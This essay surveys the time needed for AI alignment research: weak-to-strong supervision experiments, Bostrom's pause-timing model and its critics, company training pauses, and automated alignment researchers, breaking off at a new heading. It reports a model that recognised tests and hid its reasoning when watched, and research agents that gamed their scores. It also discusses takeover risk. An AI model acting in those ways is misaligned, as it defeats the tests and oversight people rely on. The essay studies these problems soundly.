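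Nobody knows how developers will build superhuman models. The experiments were also simpler than real alignment, since most of the tasks asked for a choice between two answers. The team did not test training another model against a reward model made this way, which is when reward hacking would appear. One of their suggestions for a closer analogy was to have eight- and nine-year-olds supervise the strongest current models, which are trained on plenty of human writing and can presumably predict a child's mistakes.

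The differences in copying and in training text would both make the experiment easier than the real problem, so present models are more useful for ruling out oversight methods than for validating them. A method that fails when GPT-2 supervises GPT-4 is unlikely to work when people supervise a superintelligence, but one that succeeds may have done so only because the conditions were easier.

### How much ability the student needs

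Weak-to-strong generalization also provides direct evidence for the weak reply. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on hundreds of versions of two open models, Pythia and OLMo, saved at different points in training. Each had about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and its supervisor had about one billion. The task was to predict which answers people would find more helpful or less harmful.

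Early versions of the large model, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia's 154, failed to beat the supervisor. Later versions beat it and improved for a while before levelling off. In a simplified mathematical model, Yao and colleagues prove that a student with no earlier training stays close to random guessing, even if it has the correct answers. With enough relevant earlier training, the student starts near the right solution, and even faulty labels move it closer until the supervisor's bias stops further progress.

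Researchers studying only the early versions would have concluded that the idea didn't work. But the effect appeared in models far less capable than the best available when the Superalignment team ran its experiments, so observing it didn't require anything close to superintelligence.

Researchers can sometimes bring an existing model up to a capability threshold without waiting for a better one. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* tested Qwen and Llama models that learned mathematics, science and graph problems from weak supervision. Some improved steadily and learned reasoning that carried over to new problems. Others' rewards soon stopped rising, and they gave correct answers after reasoning that didn't justify them, which suggests they had memorised the answers. Training the failing models on written-out reasoning first enabled them to generalise, and further training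 on text strengthened the effect. Researchers who had waited for the next generation of models might have credited the newer models with a gain the old ones could have made.

### Better scores

Later work has raised PGR well above the 2023 results. Several teams started with the student's tendency to learn its supervisor's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a largely theoretical study, stresses the quality of the weak model, including whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and warns against training the student to rely on it too heavily. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that discarding wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions, so that the student does badly on hard ones. Its method improves both the labels and the questions, and reached a PGR of up to 100% on mathematics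 with some models.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate from the weak model's internal activity whether each of its labels was right. They then trained the student only on the labels estimated most likely to be right. They tested this on general-knowledge questions with eight pairings of models. Compared with training on correct answers, the results were better in one pairing, worse in two, and showed no statistically significant difference in five.

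Their data also show a weakness in PGR. One of their students already scored 79.4% before this training, while its supervisor scored 52.6% and the ceiling was 87.0%. By the 2023 formula, that student had a PGR of 78% without any supervision. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring improvement from the student's own starting point. A high PGR elsewhere may partly reflect abilities the student would have shown without its supervisor's help.

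The network that estimates trust needs some correct answers to learn from. It worked when the team trained it on one multiple-choice test and used it on others, but did worse when they moved it between types of task, such as from multiple choice to chess. For superhuman AI, people would have to train it on questions they can answer and hope it still works on questions they can't.

AI agents achieved the highest score on predicting preferences. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent a week adjusting methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude then searched for better methods and reached 0.97. Applied to new tasks, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

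These experiments used a student with four billion parameters. In their technical account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that one of the leading methods gained half a point, within the noise, when they tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. They suspect that they asked the larger model for its preferences in too crude a way, and they tried only one method, so this is weak evidence that the approach can't work at that scale. They also report that ideas based on reinforcement learning, or on putting examples in the prompt, mostly failed on the small models but might work on more capable ones. Experiments on small models can therefore lead researchers to pursue methods that don't transfer and discard some that would work on stronger models.

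### Harder tests

Other researchers have made the experiment more like the real problem, usually with worse results. In the original version, the supervisor labels the same kind of material it trained on, but people overseeing superhuman AI will often face unfamiliar material. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained the supervisor on ordinary photographs and then had it label photographs corrupted in 19 ways. For 11 of the 19 types of corruption, the student was less accurate than its supervisor. The team got better results by using several weak supervisors and letting the student learn which ones to rely on.

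Some methods use no human supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports matching or exceeding human supervision without any human labels. Its method searches for a set of true and false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another, in the hope that the labels that fit together best are the correct ones.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when another pattern stands out more than the one being sought. Most methods meant to sort political statements by factual accuracy sorted them by political leaning instead. The researchers also tried training sets in which nearly every example was correct, as is likely in a search for rare malicious code, and mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that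 have no right answer. No technique did reliably well on any of these challenges, including techniques that train on easy questions in order to answer hard ones. Combining methods helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues argue that earlier tests may have made the methods look better than they are because they lacked such complications.

How much the two models differ also matters. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that, across 12 pairs of models, the student gained more on tasks where it differed more from its supervisor. They also found that the mistakes of leading models are becoming more alike as the models improve, which is a problem for any plan in which each generation of AI supervises the next. Human supervisors might do better because their mistakes are probably less like a model's, but a superhuman model that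 can predict those mistakes could still learn to repeat them.

A weak supervisor may also be more useful as a critic than as a labeler. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) argues that a weak model can point out problems in an answer more easily than it can supply the right label. Helpful critiques improved the strong model, but misleading ones could leave it worse off than no critiques. This fits the debate experiments, where a critic helped only if it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could.

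### Preparing for models that do not exist yet

For questions that only future models can answer, the weak reply implies that nobody can finish before those models arrive, but not that work should wait until then. Suppose the models arrive in year 4. Researchers need three years to write the tests, collect the questions and train the people who will use them, then two years to run the experiments and improve the method. If they prepare in advance, they finish in year 6. If they wait for the models before starting, they finish in year 9.

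As Ord would point out, researchers can prepare for the wrong kind of AI, and a test designed for chatbots might be useless for another kind. The safest preparations work with many kinds of model. The 2023 experiment needs only one strong model, one weak model and a task with known answers, so people can repeat it with each new generation and see whether PGR rises or falls. Canavan and colleagues have published their data and code, so others can try the same traps on new models.

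Even in the better case, the last two years of work come after the models exist. The plan succeeds only if people can study those models for two years before the models do irreversible harm.

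## Whether there will be time to do the research once strong models exist

Researchers could get those two years in two ways. AI might improve slowly enough that systems worth experimenting on exist for years before any system can do irreversible harm. Or developers might reach a dangerous level of ability quickly and then pause while researchers study the resulting systems. The second way appeals to people who want the benefits of AI soon, but it works only if developers can stop and stay stopped for as long as the research takes.

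### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in detail for moving fast and then pausing. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. A more skilful surgeon may be available later, but the patient may die while waiting.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that if superintelligence went well, it would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and they would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching it raises their life expectancy if

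(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the probability that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any x below about 97%.

Waiting may be better still if safety research lowers the risk x in the meantime. In Bostrom's fuller model, researchers can study only weaker systems before AGI exists (phase 1), so the risk falls at a moderate rate. Once they have AGI (phase 2), they can probe it, restrict it and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects this to bring a "safety windfall", a burst of progress that fades as researchers solve the easier problems.

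Each stage lowers the remaining risk by some fraction a year. If that fraction is g₁ in a stage lasting t₁ years, g₂ in the next stage and so on, then

risk at launch = initial risk × (1 − g₁)^t₁ × (1 − g₂)^t₂ × …

In one of Bostrom's settings, AGI is available immediately and launching it at once would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone. The risk then falls as follows.

| Stage after AGI exists | Length | Fall in risk per year | Risk at the end of the stage |
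|---|---|---|---|
| 2a: first experiments on the real system | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| 2b: easiest problems solved, AI tools still helping | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| 2c: slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| 2d: fundamental research | No end | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

At this setting, the best pause in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is 1.3 years, which ends just as stage 2c begins. The risk falls by almost nine percentage points in the last year of that pause, but another year would lower it by only 1.3 points, from 26.1% to 24.8%. That reduction is too small to justify the delay, because the model assumes that each person has a 2.5% chance of dying from something else during the extra year, discounts benefits by 3% a year, and treats life after a successful launch as twice as good as life now.

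People who followed this advice would launch a system they thought had about a one in four chance of killing everyone, because the remaining risk, though still high, was falling too slowly.

The same reasoning can favour reaching AGI sooner and then pausing before launch, a policy Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is five years away and safety research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. The risk falls from 50% to 39% by the time AGI arrives, and a 1.3-year pause brings it down to 20%. If people could have AGI immediately, however, Bostrom's calculation favours taking it, pausing for the same 1.3 years and launching at a risk of 26%. They would accept six more percentage points of risk to get the benefits five years earlier.

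Bostrom also considers people who don't know how dangerous their system is and have to test it. He assumes that the chance of failing a test equals the system's current risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Even such weak tests help, because people can launch early after several passes and wait after failures. In the schedule above, if the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 years to about 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

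### Where the short pause comes from

Bostrom assumes, for illustration, that the risk from superintelligence falls by 70% or 25% a year, but nobody has measured such rates. He gives good reasons to expect faster progress once the real system exists. The history of research on debate supports this to some extent, since experiments in ordinary language became possible only when models could argue.

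In the model, every month of research makes the system a little safer, but serial research may give little protection until somebody completes the last step. Suppose the risk stays at 50% until researchers finish a new oversight method, and then drops to 10%. With Bostrom's death rate, discount rate and doubled quality of life, people would do better to wait for this method than to launch at once, even if it took almost 19 years. Allowing for their dislike of risk, as Bostrom does, would make an even longer wait worthwhile. The case for the short pause therefore depends on most of the progress coming early, which people who expect a long lead time doubt.

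The model also overstates how deadly waiting is. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. This is less than 0.8% of the world's population, whereas the model's rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths a year. The rates differ because the model spreads deaths evenly over time to get an average of 40 more years of life, while most people alive today will die several decades from now. Bostrom's variations of the model suggest that this affects how long the best pause is. If the death rate during the pause fell to about 0.07% a year, the rate he expects after a successful launch, the best pause at the 50% setting would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. The present death rate lies between 0.07% and 2.5%.

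### Whose interests count

All these results concern only people alive now. Bostrom states this restriction and leaves the interests of future generations, who would never exist if everyone died, for later work. When readers objected, he replied that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, but thought it could be part of a more complicated view.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds the restriction especially strange coming from Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. He worries that policymakers will take the conclusions literally and forget the restriction. He also objects that the model counts people's well-being but mostly ignores what they want. He thinks that most people, if offered a thousand-year life in exchange for a 20% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030, would find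 the offer absurd. He would not let anyone take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

Another reader objected on moral grounds that Bostrom's simplest calculation makes a 97% chance of killing everyone exactly as bad as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept the certain killing, yet the gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because it will probably leave no survivors to have descendants. Bostrom replied that he meant the calculation to show only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable.

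Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, examined Bostrom's model in a 2026 essay on restraining AI development. Under his simpler rule, delay is worthwhile as long as each year of it lowers the risk from AI by more than the risk people face from other causes that year. For individuals, he puts that other risk at 0.75% a year, the share of the world's population that dies annually. For civilisation, he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from another cause, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Delay would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 percentage points and one point a year. Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily manage this for years, though maybe not for decades.

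Applying his two figures to Bostrom's schedule, again with a 50% initial risk, gives very different answers.

| What people weigh the delay against | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's death rate, discount rate and better life after launch | 1.3 years | 26% |
| A 0.75% yearly chance of death | 6.3 years | 20% |
| A 0.1% yearly chance of another existential catastrophe | About 78 years | 5% |

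The table shows that the case for a short pause depends largely on whose interests Bostrom counts and how he discounts them. Someone who accepted his whole account of safety research, including the windfall, could still want to wait for many years. The 78-year pause is unrealistic, though, because it assumes that fundamental research keeps lowering the risk by 2% a year for seven decades and that nobody breaks the pause.

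### Stopping at the brink

In Bostrom's model, whoever has AGI can pause for as long as they like. Soares's 2022 essay questions this in an imaginary conversation with an unusually conscientious AI developer. The developer speeds up AI now so that there will be something to study, and promises to pause at the brink.

Soares doubts that there will be much time for the research at the brink. Different groups often make the same discovery at about the same time, so one developer's rivals would not be far behind. He expects researchers to publish most of the crucial ideas before they see the need for secrecy. Computer security is generally poor, so thieves could steal much of the rest. Excited people at the brink may also persuade themselves that it is fine to continue.

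The developer replies that there may be few calendar years left by then but many more researcher-years, because the best minds will want to work on the problem, people will take it much more seriously once it is close, and solving it will be worth a lot of money. Soares answers that none of this would shorten the serial work. He expects a handful of years at that stage, if people are lucky, which is far too few for the 25-year chains of serial work in his toy model.

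A developer that pauses alone has only as much time as its lead over its rivals. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. However, he says it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead is a few months. The kind of pause he likes best is therefore much shorter than the 1.3 years his model favours in the 50% setting, unless the competitor agrees to stop too.

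A longer pause would require government action or an international agreement. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. If it exempts national security, AI development may move into military programmes with less oversight. A temporary ban could become permanent, and the system for enforcing it could make governments more totalitarian.

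One item on his list concerns how the overseer gap opens. If developers stop training larger systems while chips and algorithms keep improving, they could use several years of accumulated improvements at once when the pause ends, and AI might leap ahead. A badly designed pause could thus make the gap open abruptly instead of gradually, and deprive people of the chance to learn from the systems in between.

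Carlsmith shares many of these worries, especially that a worldwide pause would concentrate power, but he thinks people give up on cooperation too quickly. He imagines two rival countries. Each thinks the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does, because it trusts its own safety work more. If both go slowly, the risk is 10%. A country that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush too. But if it expects its rival to hold back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning the race may not be worth that. Each country can therefore have good reason to keep to a slowdown, as long as it believes the other will.

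Carlsmith chose these numbers to illustrate the logic. He admits that a government that didn't believe in the danger would rush regardless, and says that cheating can be hard to detect. Still, the example shows that competition doesn't necessarily rule out a long pause. But if each government assumes that the other will race, they may end up in a race that neither wanted.

He doubts that a single pause is the right approach. He would prefer lasting rules that require developers to meet a safety standard before each new stage of AI development. This fits the lead-time argument, because overseers need enough time at every step. Carlsmith adds that restraint is still needed if AI systems do the research, because it matters how much time they have.

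### Christiano's case for slowing down now

Paul Christiano, who co-invented RLHF and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, gave three public Hinton Lectures in November 2026, speaking only for himself. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and roughly a 50% chance of one if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He argued that developers should probably slow down immediately so that they could stop later, when stopping would matter most.

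In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if AI development continues at its current pace. He fears that stopping partway would by then have serious downsides, partly because AI companies have weak security. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back to make it safer, somebody might steal the system or the techniques for building it. He also doubts that companies assess risk and govern themselves well enough to notice in time that things are going wrong.

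Suppose a company finishes a dangerous system and its researchers need two years to make it safe. After six months, thieves copy the system and start using it without precautions. The safety research is needed by then but is still eighteen months from complete, and the company can no longer prevent the harm by holding the system back. If the company had spent an extra year on security before building the system, it might have kept thieves out for the full two years.

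This gives an early slowdown a use that the earlier worked examples left out. In those examples, a pause before the warning delayed the warning and the deadline equally, so people who waited for the warning gained nothing. But if companies use the pause to improve security, they can lengthen the period between the arrival of strong models and the deadline, when researchers most need time. Christiano and Bostrom can therefore agree that time with the finished system is especially valuable. They differ over how to get it, since moving quickly to AGI helps only if developers can stop when they reach it.

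The argument needs only the premise that thieves would probably succeed before researchers did. It doesn't depend on Christiano's forecasts, which he describes as subjective and unsupported by any quantitative model. The main difficulty is that a company that slows down alone uses up the lead it would need for a later pause. If its rivals keep going, a developer with no better security may end up with the most powerful system.

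How long the slowdown would last depends on its purpose. In Patel's summary, Christiano wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their systems and research secrets. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, a commentary by thezvi (2026), sets a stricter condition, that both security and alignment should be ready. Companies already know much about how to improve security, so they could plan that work. A pause that also waited for alignment would last for the whole lead time, which nobody knows. Patel reports that Christiano doesn't give any current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and that the hope is for AI systems to find a solution while they are rapidly improving. That also depends on being able to slow down at that point.

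### What developers have done so far

AI companies have started to slow parts of their work, but only briefly. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. It used the time to improve security and run more safety tests.

The tests were inconclusive. Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. As Bostrom's remark about letting results change decisions implies, a pause is much less useful if developers don't extend it when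 tests are inconclusive.

Anthropic has gone somewhat further. In September, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, as ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company is continuing smaller-scale research, but it has paused public releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work to make AI more powerful).

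The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. One likely reason the effect is so small is that Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work would continue during the delay. Six weeks could still be enough to repair a known security weakness or apply an existing safety method more carefully.

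If the record so far is any guide, the time available once strong models exist isn't long enough to develop a new method. Even Constitutional AI took three months to go from publication to use, and learning from human preferences took more than four and a half years. Bostrom's 1.3 years would be long enough for the first but not the second, and a six-week delay is too short for either.

The 14-day wait comes at a better time than the training delay, because researchers will already have the new model and can study it before it helps to build a stronger one. Yet even at the fastest rate in Bostrom's schedule, a 70% fall in risk per year, two weeks of work would lower a 50% risk only to about 48%. The wait is more valuable as practice, because if Anthropic can hold back a new model for 14 days while competitors advance, it may learn what it would lose by waiting longer and which research to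 do first.

Much longer pauses have only been proposed. Rodriguez and Cox describe a scenario called Plan A, in which countries stop advancing AI in the mid-2030s, once it outperforms top human experts. If alignment is still unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely. In their account, alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. The pauses companies have actually made would be long enough only if AI systems could do in weeks the kind of research that has so far taken people years.

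## Whether AI researchers can shorten the lead time

Leike expects AI systems to become about that fast. In 2023 he told Filan that a good way to keep up with a fast takeoff would be automated researchers that did "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". Automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work, has this goal. It suggests a reply to the lead-time argument. Suppose AI systems eventually do 2,000 researcher-years of work a week. If the 620 people in the 2025 count of technical safety staff spend three years on oversight before then, they will complete 1,860 researcher-years. The AI systems could do the same amount in six and a half days, so waiting for them would set the work back by only that long.

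Someone who gives this reply can accept that adequate oversight methods don't exist and that people would need years to produce them. They deny only that the work will take AI systems years too. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Carlsmith considers automated alignment research crucial and that AI companies fear humanity will otherwise, in Greenblatt's words, get "left in the dust".

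### Leike's plan

The main goal of OpenAI's 2023 team was to build the automated researcher. Leike expected AI to take over one kind of task after another, rather than replace the team's members one by one, while people moved on to whatever was left. If people still do a share h of the work and AI does the rest almost instantly, total output can rise by a factor of up to 1/h. Automating 90% of the work could raise output tenfold, and automating 99.9% a thousandfold. Leike wanted to reach 99% or 99.9%.

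Some of these tasks are ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing the code for an experiment and running it. Leike expected AI companies to automate these anyway, because the same skills make models more capable. He thought his own team should automate the decisions specific to alignment, such as which experiments to run to improve scalable oversight. Experts disagree about these decisions, so he expected faster progress on them to make a large difference.

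Leike thought each task could stay small. For example, people could give the system a finished paper, ask what to try next, and score its suggestion immediately, so the system would never have to pursue a goal for years. Filan objected that nobody can choose the next experiment well without knowing what the whole project is for. Leike answered that people could put the wider goals in the instructions. He admitted that splitting up the work might make the system less capable, but he thought some inefficiency was acceptable because the system wouldn't have to compete for customers.

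The first automated researcher would work out how to align a somewhat better version of itself, rather than try to align superintelligence directly. That version would then do the same for the next. Leike supposed that the final solution would look quite different from present methods, and hoped it would include mathematical guarantees. According to Transformer, he still thinks it is "much easier" to build a trustworthy model that is as good as people at alignment research than to align AI smarter than people.

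### How far the lead time can shrink

A thousandfold rise in output doesn't make a research programme finish a thousand times sooner. If a share s of the lead time can't be sped up, and the rest goes k times faster, then

new lead time = old lead time × (s + (1 − s) / k)

Suppose a method has an eight-year lead time, a quarter of that time can't be shortened, and AI does the rest ten times faster. The new lead time is 8 × (0.25 + 0.075), or 2.6 years. Even if AI did its share instantly, two years would remain. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used it to show how little a program gains from extra processors when some of its steps must run in order.

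AI might shorten serial work more than extra people could, because a system that thinks ten times faster than a person can take each step of an argument ten times faster. But some delays don't depend on thinking speed. Leike noted that large training runs usually take a few months. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) warn in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that some failures may appear only when AI agents work for days at a time, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Companies and governments also need time to adopt a method.

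Chen and colleagues suggest reducing the waiting by training a model to predict how experiments will turn out, so that researchers run only the most promising ones. Researchers could also save time by skipping long tests or approving results they hadn't read, but then they would have an unvalidated method.

The formula also shows which early work is still worth doing. In the example, six of the eight years are compressible and shrink to about seven months. Finishing one of those six years of work in advance therefore saves only five weeks, while finishing one of the two incompressible years in advance saves a whole year. The claim that years of early work will save only days is roughly right about compressible research but badly wrong about incompressible research.

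### Faster research brings the deadline nearer

AI systems that can do alignment research can also help build more capable AI, which brings the deadline closer. The table uses the eight-year programme and the five-year gap between warning and deadline from the earlier worked example. It assumes that work starts at the warning and that AI research speeds up at the same time.

| Speed of the compressible research | Lead time | AI progress as now: 5 years available | Twice as fast: 2.5 years | Four times as fast: 1.25 years |
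|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 8 years | 3 years late | 5.5 years late | 6.75 years late |
| 2 times faster | 5 years | Just in time | 2.5 years late | 3.75 years late |
| 10 times faster | 2.6 years | 2.4 years early | 0.1 years late | 1.35 years late |
| 100 times faster | 2.06 years | 2.9 years early | 0.4 years early | 0.8 years late |

If AI progress doubles in speed, making the compressible research ten times faster is not quite enough. If AI progress quadruples in speed, no speed-up of that research is enough, because the two incompressible years alone exceed the fifteen months available.

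The doubling may already have happened at one company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

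Outsiders can't fully check these findings, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that its index covers easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. Still, the result surprised some well-informed people. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

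METR's report also suggests how much research AI has yet to speed up. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. But if both figures were accurate and covered the same period, the compression formula would imply that almost half of the company's research process had not sped up.

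Leike argued that AI help would benefit alignment more than capabilities research because the alignment community is much smaller. Suppose 600 people work on alignment and 60,000 on capabilities, and each group gets the equivalent of 6,000 AI workers. The alignment workforce grows to eleven times its original size, while the capabilities workforce grows by a tenth. However, if AI instead makes every researcher ten times as productive, the ratio between the two fields stays the same. AI workers also need chips, and OpenAI's leadership routinely refused the 2023 team's requests for more.

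Leike also pointed out that even if an AI system could improve its successor, training that successor would still take months, and people could use the first system for alignment research in the meantime. That time helps if the oversight problem needs a few months of work, but it does little for research that takes at least two years, unless companies also accept the kind of restraint that Carlsmith proposes.

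### Problems that already have a score

METR's figures concern capabilities. The best evidence on alignment comes from experiments in which AI agents try to raise a score, and the agents have done very well in them.

Chen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to correct ten known faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion). Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. Five agents worked on each fault at once. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents posted their results to a shared forum and could build on one another's code.

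For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

fraction closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

They then took the geometric mean of these fractions. Because this mean multiplies the fractions together, a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one extra benchmark secret from the agents.

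For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the result on the secret benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers covered, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

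The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because people had no chance to see a score and try again, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. But when Chen and colleagues gave some agents a human idea to start from, those agents did no better than the ones that chose their own direction, so an experienced person's suggestion seems to add little for faults like these.

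Another of their experiments resembles Leike's plan for each generation of models to align the next. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. The experiment is therefore evidence that AI can do much of the routine work cheaply, but weaker evidence on whether it can align a successor far more capable than its supervisors.

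The weak-to-strong experiment that Anthropic published in April also had a clear score, the share of the performance gap recovered. Nine copies of Claude far outdid two human researchers in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But when Anthropic didn't give each copy a different starting point, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. This is the duplication that Trammell warned would limit parallel research. There was also no significant gain on a commercial model, which shows that results on even a well-measured problem need testing at full scale.

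The agents also looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In Anthropic's experiment, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics question was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. They point out that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

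### Choosing and judging research

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision because success had a single objective measure, and it acknowledges that most alignment problems aren't nearly as clear-cut. For those problems, someone has to decide which ideas are worth testing and what the results mean. Current models are much worse at making these judgments than at raising a score.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would choose the higher-scoring proposal 77% of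 the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than chance, though it reached 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with people. One reader of *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both sides, since the researchers seemed to spend only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

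The human results are also a problem for Leike's plan. Before discussion and filtering, the estimated agreement between researchers was only 53%. Leike could still be right that research is easier to evaluate than to produce, because a finished paper is easier to judge than a proposal. But an automated researcher has to choose among proposals constantly, and people who barely agree on the choice can't give it a very clear training signal.

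Studies of other research fields have found a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models papers from 2025 or earlier and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, the models chose the same tasks and methods as people but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper, which suggests that the models had not simply seen opportunities people missed.

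Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, looked at small experiments instead. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 experiments, and a separate system then attempted all of them, including those the models had ranked last. AI judges considered 194 sound, valuable and new, of which 73 were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. The models' top choices were better than random ones, but not clearly better than the experiment each model had written down first. So the models had plenty of worthwhile ideas but showed little skill in choosing between them. The count of good ideas is less certain because the AI judges may share some of the models' blind spots.

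Anthropic suggests that agents could make up for poor judgment by trying a huge number of ideas. This works when tests are quick. Five agents can make 150 attempts in 15 hours if each test takes 30 minutes, but they need 30 weeks if each test takes a week. Research on long-running agents is likely to be closer to the second case, so choosing which ideas to test matters more there. Trying many ideas also helps only if somebody can recognise the ones that succeed. Anthropic therefore thinks the main bottleneck in alignment research could shift from having ideas to evaluating them.

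### Why automated oversight research needs oversight

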